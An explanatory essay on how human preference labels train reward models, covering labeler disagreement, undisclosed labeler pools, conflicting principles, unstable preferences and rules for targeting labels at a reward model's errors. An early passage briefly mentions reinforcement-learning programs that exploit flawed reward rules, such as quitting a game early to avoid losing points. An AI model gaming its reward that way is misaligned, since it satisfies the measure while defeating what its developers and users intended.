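# Who decides the hard cases when preference labeling targets a reward model's errors

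## How human comparisons train a model, and who makes them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, instead of on a definition of good behavior that an engineer writes in advance. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use it to turn a model that already writes fluent text into one whose answers people find helpful and safe. The judgments are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. These comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly collect them for cases where the trained system seems to be wrong or unsure. People disagree about many of those cases, so the answer the model learns may depend on which person the developer asked.

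In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The rule that assigns the reward is very hard to write for most of what people want from a machine, and programs exploit the gaps in a bad rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's preferences between behaviors instead. This approach was later also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits language well because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

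### From a choice to a score

A language model writes two responses to a prompt, the text a user might type. A labeler, someone paid to compare or rate model outputs, reads both and picks one. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, and the labeler's pick is the pair's label. The label records only which response the labeler thought was better, so both may be wrong.

Developers have collected and used comparisons in different ways. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies and found the fullest accounts in the oldest documents. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The same year, Anthropic's labelers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued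 from the one they chose. They also marked how strongly they preferred it, but Anthropic discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and used only the direction of the choice for the rest. OpenAI discarded ties. Meta kept more of this information for its Llama 2 model in 2023. Its labelers graded each preference on four levels, the lowest being "negligibly better/unsure", and training pushed the two responses' scores further apart when the preference was stronger.

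From many such labels the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 0.4 higher than B, the predicted chance that A is picked is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60 percent. A gap of 2.9 gives about 95 percent, and equal scores give exactly 50 percent.

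Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made. The standard training rule penalizes the negative logarithm of that probability, so each label pushes the gap between the scores with a force equal to the probability the formula had given to the other answer. If the gap is 2.9 in favor of A, a labeler who picks A pushes with a force of only 0.05, while one who picks B pushes back with 0.95. At a gap of 0.4, the forces are 0.40 and 0.60, so the label has a considerable effect either way. Labels on pairs that the reward model already scores confidently and correctly are therefore close to wasted, which is the main economic reason to look for pairs it is unsure about or gets wrong.

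The 60 percent is ambiguous, though. Every labeler might be unsure and choose A six times in ten, or six labelers in ten might firmly prefer A while the other four firmly prefer B. The formula assigns the same gap in both cases.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. No person needs to read these responses. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as an advantage of a separate reward model, since a limited set of labeled examples can then guide learning on a much larger unlabeled set. A labeler's choices therefore affect responses to prompts the labeler never saw. Some later projects, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2, use a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which can train the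 language model on the human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### One label per pair, and machines for the rest

Most pairs enter training with a single label. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the major public preference datasets either have one labeler per pair or merge several labels into one. Under a majority vote among three labelers, a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous choice.

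Long before chatbots, researchers in language processing worked on tasks such as tagging parts of speech, which they assumed had one correct solution. They checked labels using agreement rates and gold labels. The agreement rate is how often labelers give the same answer as one another, or as a reference answer. A gold label is an answer treated as correct, against which labelers or models are scored. Both appear on a small scale in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose. Two researchers independently made each of 1,300 yes-or-no judgments about the companies and matched on all but 138, an agreement rate of 89.4 percent. They then discussed the 138 and settled on one answer for each.

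That works when there are written criteria to discuss. Preference labelers rarely confer, and their differences often come from more than misreading a rule. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public datasets that kept several labels per pair, in which over 30 percent of the examples had some disagreement.

People no longer supply all the labels. An AI judge, a language model that compares or rates responses in place of a human, can apply written principles to as many pairs as a developer will pay to process. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, dates from 2022. In mathematics, a program can check which answer is right. By 2024 Meta's team reported that most of the training data for Llama 3 came from models. Lambert, who has bought human preference data, explains why replacing it is so appealing. He says a small contract with a labeling vendor costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly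 batches over about six weeks, the buyer often has to throw out much of the early material, and many new teams skip human data altogether. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and machine labels used to train the latest models.

Developers that still pay people to compare responses have good reason to choose those comparisons carefully. In active learning, the model being trained is used to select which items get labeled next, such as pairs of responses with nearly equal scores. When developers combine this with AI judges, people label only a subset of the comparisons, selected because they are hard for the model.

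### What developers disclose about labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers, and it published the instructions it gave them. Anthropic's 2022 labelers all lived in the United States, 68 percent were white, and most had degrees. Its researchers wrote that they mostly let the labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

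Developers later disclosed less about their labelers. Chalkidis checked each model family's documents against the same ten questions and graded the answers from 0 to 4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever provided detailed information, and all three provided much less, or none, with later models. He found no information on how labelers were hired, selected or prepared for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Citing his survey, Xu and colleagues write that major developers virtually stopped reporting labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022. This is correct for backgrounds, but the date is slightly early for training. In July 2023 Meta still described tests of reading, writing and judgment on sensitive topics, although Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who compared responses took them or only those who wrote example answers. He suspects that companies were protecting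 trade secrets, but also thinks that they had turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, had little new to report about human feedback, and were using less of it.

Developers did not resume the practice in 2025. In the system card released with its Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that the training data included material from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". It listed "human feedback" among its techniques on its transparency page and, as Chalkidis notes, acknowledged that workers on outside platforms select preferred outputs, but it did not describe those workers. OpenAI did not explain in its GPT-5 documentation how it used human preference data, if it used any.

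Wan and colleagues' scores fit this. Twelve of their hundred questions concern how a company acquires data. OpenAI earned 8 percent of those points, Anthropic 25, Google and Meta 33 each, and Mistral and xAI none. IBM earned all of them, so disclosure is evidently possible. These percentages are only a rough guide to openness about labelers, because most of the twelve questions cover other matters, such as web crawling and licensed text. Three concern data made by people: where it comes from, what instructions the workers received, and how they work, where, and for what pay. A company could answer all three in full without revealing its labelers' ages, education or opinions, or how it picked them.

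The average total score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions out of a hundred. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that participation also fell, from 74 percent of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI developers disclose little about the people who label their data. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the research organization SOMO, Silva had to use press reports, union statements and company publications to establish that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia buy data work from at least 30 intermediary firms. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to name the annotation services used for their models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit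 that tracks what model providers publish, found that providers had released no research on the risks of worker abuse and labor sourcing. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all its human preference data and their collection methods. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 by that December. Even a list of data sources would not necessarily describe the labelers.

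Academic researchers have partly moved in the other direction. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compares language-processing research from 2018–2021 with that from 2022–2025. The share reporting the total number of annotators rose from 49.5 to 68.4 percent, and the share reporting annotator training rose from 12.9 to 21.0 percent. But the share reporting how many people labeled each item fell from 68.9 to 63.2 percent, and without that number a reader cannot tell whether a label reflects a consensus or one person's opinion.

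### The weight of a disputed label

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2023 that the bias he was "most nervous about" was that of the human raters. Survey researchers still quote him, for instance in a short course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026). How much that bias matters depends on which pairs the raters compare.

If 95 percent of labelers would prefer response A in a pair, two labelers drawn at random will disagree 9.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If labelers split 60 to 40, two of them will disagree 48 percent of the time. Suppose one pair in ten splits 60 to 40, the rest split 95 to 5, and a developer buys 1,000 human labels, one per pair. If it assigns them to pairs at random, a different set of labelers would have answered about 134 of the pairs differently. If it uses all 1,000 on the divided pairs, that number rises to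 about 480. With the same budget and number of labelers, more than three times as many labels depend on who gave them, and the reward model generalizes from each of them to responses that no labeler will read.

Real targeting is less exact than this, and how closely a model's errors coincide with human disagreement is an empirical question. But if human labels go mainly to disputed pairs, the people who label those pairs have influence over the model out of proportion to their number. It therefore matters who they are and what justifies letting them decide these cases.

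## What makes a comparison a hard case

When two labelers pick different responses from the same preference pair, one of them may have misread it. Or both may have read it carefully but want different things from an answer. The developer's principles may favor each response in a different respect, or favor neither. The labelers may also have had no preference until the task required them to state one.

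A pair is a hard case if competent labelers disagree about it, if stated principles conflict or don't cover it, or if labelers have no stable preference. Researchers discuss all three as disagreement but measure them differently, and a pair can be hard in one way and easy in another. A developer who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy. Using more careful labelers will not resolve a disagreement between people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and polling more labelers will not help if none of them has a settled view.

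### Labeler error

A label is an error if the labeler would withdraw it after seeing what they had missed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. A chatbot had repeated the user's message word for word instead of answering it. One labeler scored this reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The 1 is sensible for a malfunction, but the 47 suggests the labeler had not read the reply.

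Most preference pairs have no gold label to check against, so researchers ask the same person the same question again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labeler disagreement, cites a study in which people answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. That figure is not quite an error rate, because people also change their answers when they are torn, and someone who has misunderstood the instructions can make the same mistake every time. Xu and Jurgens therefore separate systematic variation in labels, which a model can learn, from random variation, which is noise. For example, a labeler's lasting preference for plain language is systematic, while a misclick at the end of a long shift is random.

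Even a low error rate produces a lot of disagreement when several people label each pair. If each labeler mislabels an easy pair 5 percent of the time, the chance that four labelers will not all agree is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴, or nearly 19 percent. Counting every pair with a dissenting label therefore overstates how often people really differ.

### Pairs that divide labelers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, using every labeler's individual answers, which the datasets' creators provided. In MultiPref, four labelers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 between the two scores as a slight preference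 and any larger difference as a significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if its labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Labelers diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Their agreement was only 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule excludes disagreements in which every preference was slight, but it doesn't exclude mistakes, since one careless "significantly better" is enough to make a pair diverge. The public version of HelpSteer2 originally left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it never saw them.

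The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of labelers' divergence into ten categories. One pair could have several causes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
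| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on style, personal preference and other factors, and another wrote 53. A request can also reasonably be read in more than one way. When a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described such a server and the other imitated its command line.

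The last row of the table covers mistakes by the models, which labelers may overlook or weigh differently. In one example, the prompt was a request for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response named a method for factoring numbers, and the other named a method for listing primes. Neither method can find a generator on its own, but a labeler who doesn't know the mathematics could not easily tell.

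Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual taste, not labeler error. The second claim is harder to accept, because almost any two responses differ in length or layout, and someone looking for such a cause will usually find one even where the dissenting labeler was just tired. To test the categories, three of the researchers independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate, at just under 0.6 on the chance-corrected scale. Still, people plausibly do differ over the factors they found. Many of the disagreements are over contested pairs, meaning pairs on which labelers divide substantially for reasons other than carelessness.

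Few of the diverging pairs raise a moral question. The four rows about refusals overlap, so their combined share can only be given as a range, which is 20 to 45 percent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4 to 8 percent in HelpSteer2. The share is higher in MultiPref partly because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contains many requests that a model might refuse. These pairs include a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, which one response answered and the other rejected as wrong in principle. How much moral authority labelers have therefore depends on the requests a developer shows them. On everyday requests, they mostly settle questions of length, layout and tone.

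### What models learn from a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters that a majority vote hides such divisions. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority labels, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B. On at least 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, they then computed the Bradley–Terry probability for the higher-scored response, which would be 0.5 if the model were undecided.

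On MultiPref, the average was 0.79 for pairs where no labeler had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.80 for pairs where labelers diverged. It rose to 0.82 where some labelers significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. On HelpSteer2, the averages for the same three groups were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.73. The reward models favored one response about as firmly when people were divided as when they agreed.

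Training on every label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. It made the MultiPref model less confident about everything, with an average confidence of 0.67 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on diverging ones. On HelpSteer2, average confidence was slightly higher on agreed pairs, as it should be, at 0.72 compared with 0.68. One likely reason the gaps are so small is that the model gives each response a single score. If 60 percent of labelers like long answers and 40 percent dislike them, the model raises the score of long answers modestly, and by the same amount whether or not labelers disagree about a particular pair.

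A small gap between the scores also did not indicate that people disagreed. With the models trained on majority labels, a sharply divided pair had a smaller gap than an agreed pair 46 percent of the time on MultiPref and 48 percent on HelpSteer2, slightly less often than chance. Two larger public reward models also did no better than chance on MultiPref, at 49 and 40 percent. Models that predict a spread of opinion did better. A developer who looks for pairs with nearly equal scores may therefore not be finding the pairs that divide people.

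Zhang and colleagues allowed an AI judge to declare ties, but it named a winner in 74 percent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, about as often as in the agreed pairs (73 percent). In HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57 percent of diverging pairs and 65 percent of agreed ones. In diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge picked the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

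The researchers found the same tendency in WildBench, a set of real user requests on which an AI judge scores language models. They read the 50 prompts that one of their own models picked as most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge scored the complying response higher every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that response lost in five of them. A developer who hands contested pairs to an AI judge therefore still lets one view prevail, which in these tests was the view that models should comply.

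### Principles that conflict or do not apply

A pair of responses can be a hard case before anyone labels it, because the developer's principles may not determine which response should win. If a developer wants a model to be helpful and also to refer people to experts, "take an aspirin" better serves the first aim and "see a doctor" the second. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often this happens. They borrow the term "discretion" from legal theory for the latitude a labeler has in such cases.

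Their method considers one principle at a time. For each, the pair gets +1 if the first response follows the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Three outcomes are possible:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and no principle favors the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each response.
- Indifference: every principle scores 0.

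A labeler has no discretion under consensus, because the principles determine the choice. Under conflict, the labeler decides which principle takes priority, and under indifference, the labeler may choose for any reason or none. Rewriting the principles tends to reduce one of these problems while increasing the other. Adding principles turns some indifferent pairs into consensus but creates new conflicts, and narrowing principles reduces conflict but makes them apply to fewer pairs.

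Buyl and colleagues applied this to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected in 2022, and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on drafting a chatbot's principles with public input. These include being as helpful as possible and never endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged every pair against every principle.

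The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and the labels on those pairs show which principles the labelers put first. In HH-RLHF, labelers didn't side with any principle every time, but they sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

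Labelers went against the consensus in 28.9 percent of the consensus cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary use of discretion. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the helpfulness labels went against the consensus in 20 percent of cases and the safety labels in 14 percent.

"Arbitrary" is a strong word for this, because the labelers had never seen the 21 principles and Anthropic had mostly let them interpret "harmful" for themselves. If one principle favors a response and the other twenty are indifferent, that counts as a consensus, whereas a twenty-to-one split counts as a conflict. The percentages also depend on the list of principles, which contradicts itself, since one principle puts the common good above individual preferences and rights and another puts individual liberty above collective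 welfare.

Some of the labels that go against the consensus are probably slips, which a reward model should partly average out. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF labels, and the models went against the consensus in 22 and 23 percent of cases, only slightly less often than the labelers did. This suggests that most of the labelers' disagreements with the consensus follow a pattern that a model can learn. The evidence is not conclusive, because the reward models matched only about 75 percent of the human labels, and some of their disagreements with the consensus may be errors.

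### GPT-4o as the judge of principles

The whole analysis assumes that GPT-4o can tell which response follows a principle better. Buyl and colleagues call such a judge an oracle and acknowledge that the assumption has limits, since even a principle like rejecting cruelty takes judgment to apply. They tested whether GPT-4o's answers depended on which response came first and removed the cases where they did, which made up 0.7 percent of HH-RLHF and 3 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF. This check shows that GPT-4o's remaining answers were consistent, but not that they were correct.

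In a more revealing test, Buyl and colleagues asked several language models which response was better overall, without mentioning any principles, and counted how often each model went against the consensus. GPT-4o did so in 0.65 percent of cases in HH-RLHF and 0.93 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 9.3 and 6.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 and 7.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. As Buyl and colleagues explain, GPT-4o's rates were so low because it had determined the consensus and was agreeing with itself. If the consensus depended only on the pairs, models of similar ability should have matched it about equally well.

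So the consensus partly reflects GPT-4o's general preferences among responses, and an unknown share of the 28.9 percent must come from people disagreeing with those preferences, not with the principles. Human labelers departed from the consensus about two to three times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did, but language models may share biases that people lack. To measure that share, people would have to judge the same pairs against the same principles.

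One of the published examples shows the same weakness in the conflict figures. A user says that some people will be rich and some poor, and that this is how America works. One reply says that America has a problem with inequality of opportunity. The other asks whether the user thinks a hierarchy of classes is natural. GPT-4o favored the first reply under five principles, including human equality and human rights. It favored the second under one, a rule against acting as if giving official professional advice. Neither reply gives professional advice, but without this verdict the comparison would have counted as a consensus rather than a conflict.

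Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that no list of principles could avoid this difficulty. A general rule does not determine which features of a case matter or how much weight the rule should have against others, so somebody has to interpret it. That interpretation may come from the labeler, the instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the method of combining labels, and the final label shows none of this. Razeghi considers a label that goes against a consensus to be less an arbitrary choice than a misreading of the principles or a failure to heed them. But GPT-4o's verdicts are interpretations too, so a labeler who disagrees with it may have misread the principle or may have read it in a different but equally reasonable way.

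Buyl and colleagues also examined whether the labelers' priorities survive training. They ranked the principles by how often each won its conflicts, and measured the difference between two rankings as the share of principle pairs they put in opposite order. Identical rankings differ by 0 percent and unrelated ones by about 50. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models differed from the human labelers by 14 and 21 percent, so they had learned the labelers' priorities fairly well. The two language models trained with those reward models differed from the labelers by 71 and 44 percent, slightly more than before that training.

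Labelers' priorities affected the reward model but apparently not the models trained with it, which is a reason for caution about how much power labelers have. However, the experiment used small models and tested only how they chose between two given responses. The training was meant to change what the models wrote themselves, which the experiment did not examine.

### Answers without a settled preference

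Counting votes and comparing labels with principles both treat a label as a report of what the labeler prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues question this. They argue that training on human feedback assumes that people have preferences between responses, that the labeling task captures them, and that combining the labels recovers the right answer when people differ. Researchers have put great effort into the last assumption and little into the other two, but combining labels cannot recover a preference that nobody had.

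Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Later experiments showed that people also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labelers have real preferences when one response is plainly better. They expect non-attitudes or constructed preferences when a task asks about harm, political neutrality or emotional support and the labeler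 has never thought about the question.

They recommend treating each source of unreliable labels differently. Developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where labelers construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. Only genuine preferences suit methods that represent a variety of views.

A small gap in Bradley–Terry scores can express a weak preference, so defenders of current practice can argue that the formula already allows for wavering. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for a person who weighs real considerations differently from day to day, but not for a person who has no view, or whose choice depends on the wording or the order of the responses. The argument also depends on having many labels for each pair. With the usual single label, a random choice looks the same in training as a firm conviction.

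The natural way to test whether a comparison is hard is to ask the same person twice. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one labeler rated closely similar exchanges more than once, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. Fewer than half of the 136 involved identical responses, so labelers may have had good reason to score many of the others differently. The strictest comparison, which required the same prompt, response and model, left 44 cases.

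Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as products of a confusing task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One labeler scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified the second case as a constructed preference because the answer can seem either suitably balanced or evasive.

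These cases show that unstable answers exist, but not how common they are among all repeated ratings, because the researchers classified only the ratings that had changed. They also assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they were likely to classify small talk as non-attitudes, as they did in all 18 cases. Scoring a response out of 100 is also a different task from choosing between two responses. Someone might give an ordinary greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, meaning "fine" both times, and still reliably prefer it to a rude one.

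A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged to mean the same thing in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. A labeler might see differences that the researcher did not, but it is hard to explain a change from 100 to 0 that way.

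### The filtering experiment

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent labelers. They could not ask the PluriHarms labelers the same questions again, so they estimated each labeler's consistency from existing scores. They measured how widely a labeler's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They then split the group at the median ratio and called the labelers below it consistent.

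The more consistent half of labelers gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. To see whether this would change decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five labelers for each request, first from everyone and then from each half separately, and recorded whether a majority scored the request above 50. They reported that removing the inconsistent labelers flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of requests.

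The appendix gives counts instead of a percentage, which makes the 18.6 percent figure less certain. Compared with the full group of labelers, using only the consistent ones flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the inconsistent ones flipped it on 11. If there were about 91 requests, the 17 flips alone would be 18.6 percent. If there were about 150, the figure would combine both counts, and removing the inconsistent labelers would have flipped only about 11 percent. Some flips would also occur without any filtering, since two random groups of five can disagree about a borderline request. The shift of over 13 points in the average score, which the abstract attributes to filtering, is the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

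A larger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether people change their minds. Someone who scores every request about privacy near 100 has a low ratio, while someone who gives 20 to a mild request and 90 to a serious one has a high ratio, even if they would repeat both scores exactly. The method therefore tends to classify people as consistent if they find everything in a theme harmful, and as inconsistent if they make distinctions. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and strictness.

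The experiment shows that the choice of labelers can change the majority's verdict, but not that the removed scores were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who used it as a quality check would be giving stricter labelers more say over what counts as harmful. The developer would be unlikely to notice this from the group's demographics, because the labelers' age, sex, education and politics did little to predict their ratios.

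### One pair under every heading

Buyl and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The labeler chose a reply that calls this a big question and asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend. The rejected reply asks, "How do you want to persuade them?"

The principles conflict. GPT-4o rated the first reply better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and obedient. Its verdicts are easy to accept here because the first reply steers the user away from the request and the second goes along with it.

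The dataset has only one label for this pair, so we can't tell whether people disagree about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the first reply and DeepSeek-V3 picked the second, which suggests that human labelers might disagree too but doesn't establish it. If they did, their disagreement would be close to Zhang and colleagues' category of complying versus refusing.

Finding out whether labelers have a stable preference would take a second round of labeling. If ten people split six to four, and each makes the same choice a month later with the replies in the opposite order, they have a settled difference of opinion. If three people from each side switch instead, the split is still six to four, but few of the ten had a firm view. The totals are the same in both cases, and so are the scores that a reward model learns from them.

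Any of the ten might also have made a mistake, such as assuming the user was a believer who wanted to win over an atheist friend. That person would probably change the label after rereading the question. These possibilities can't be told apart from the public dataset, which records only that one person picked the first reply once.

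## How labeling is directed to the pairs a reward model gets wrong

Developers can generate far more preference pairs than they can pay people to compare. Targeted labeling directs human labels to pairs where a model seems uncertain or wrong. Labelers work through a queue of these pairs instead of a random sample. Nobody knows in advance which pairs the model gets wrong, so developers must select pairs using something they can compute.

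Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work in language processing about this kind of selection. In the 33 recent projects respondents described, the most common rule was to pick the items a model was least certain about. Users most often reported trouble with handling hard cases, followed by trouble with involving several labelers. The survey covered labeling of all kinds and drew heavily on Europeans and on people who had published on active learning. Still, these complaints are what one would expect if the items a model is uncertain about also tend to be hard for people.

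### Four selection rules

Under the simplest rule, the developer has the reward model score both responses in every pair and sends labelers the pairs with the closest scores. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that these are the pairs where a label would noticeably change the scores whichever response the labeler prefers.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested this rule on a version of Llama 3 8B. The model wrote eight responses to each instruction, which makes 28 possible pairs, and the researchers labeled only one pair per instruction. Models trained on the smallest-gap pairs did better than models trained on random pairs, and models trained on the largest-gap pairs did worst. The model's prediction matched the label 54 to 55 percent of the time on the small-gap pairs, which is close to chance, and 61 to 63 percent of the time on the large-gap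 pairs.

Another rule selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. The developer trains the models on the same labels from different random starting points and compares their scores. Suppose three models put the gap between two responses at 0.1, 0 and −0.1. All three score the responses as nearly equal. If the gaps are 3, 0 and −3, the average is also zero, but the models have not learned which response is better, so a label would help more. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, attach a set of small networks to one shared language model and use the spread of their scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does without the set and instead estimates how far the roughly 512 numbers in the model's last layer could change while still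 fitting the labels.

A third rule samples comparisons in proportion to the variance of their labels. If a share p of labelers would pick response A, the variance of one label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.09 at 90 to 10, so an evenly split comparison comes up almost three times as often as a 90 to 10 one. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, use this rule to choose which two AI models to compare on a user's prompt, in order to learn which model suits which prompts, but the reasoning also applies to preference pairs. At 90 to 10, a majority vote among three labelers finds the more popular response 97 percent of the time, while at 60 to 40 it takes about 65 labelers to reach 95 percent.

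These three rules work before anyone has labeled the pair. The fourth needs a label from a person or an AI judge. The developer trains a reward model on all the labels, then queues every pair in which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeler rejected. The model has learned general patterns from many labels, so a label that breaks those patterns may be a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a related loop used to build a series of open reward models. The developers repeatedly trained a reward model with human labels and retrieved more pairs like those it did poorly on, and AI judges guided by human preferences extended the labeling to a collection of 40 million pairs.

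### Missing knowledge and lasting division

A reward model can be unsure about a pair because it has seen few similar pairs, or because it has seen many and people disagreed about them. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge in the model and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness in the data.

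More labels remove only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If a reward model's training data had no prompts about chess openings, a few hundred labels on chess will remove most of its uncertainty about them. But if 60 percent of people prefer a detailed answer and 40 percent a short one, 65 labels will probably show which group is larger, and the next labeler will still have a 40 percent chance of preferring the short answer.

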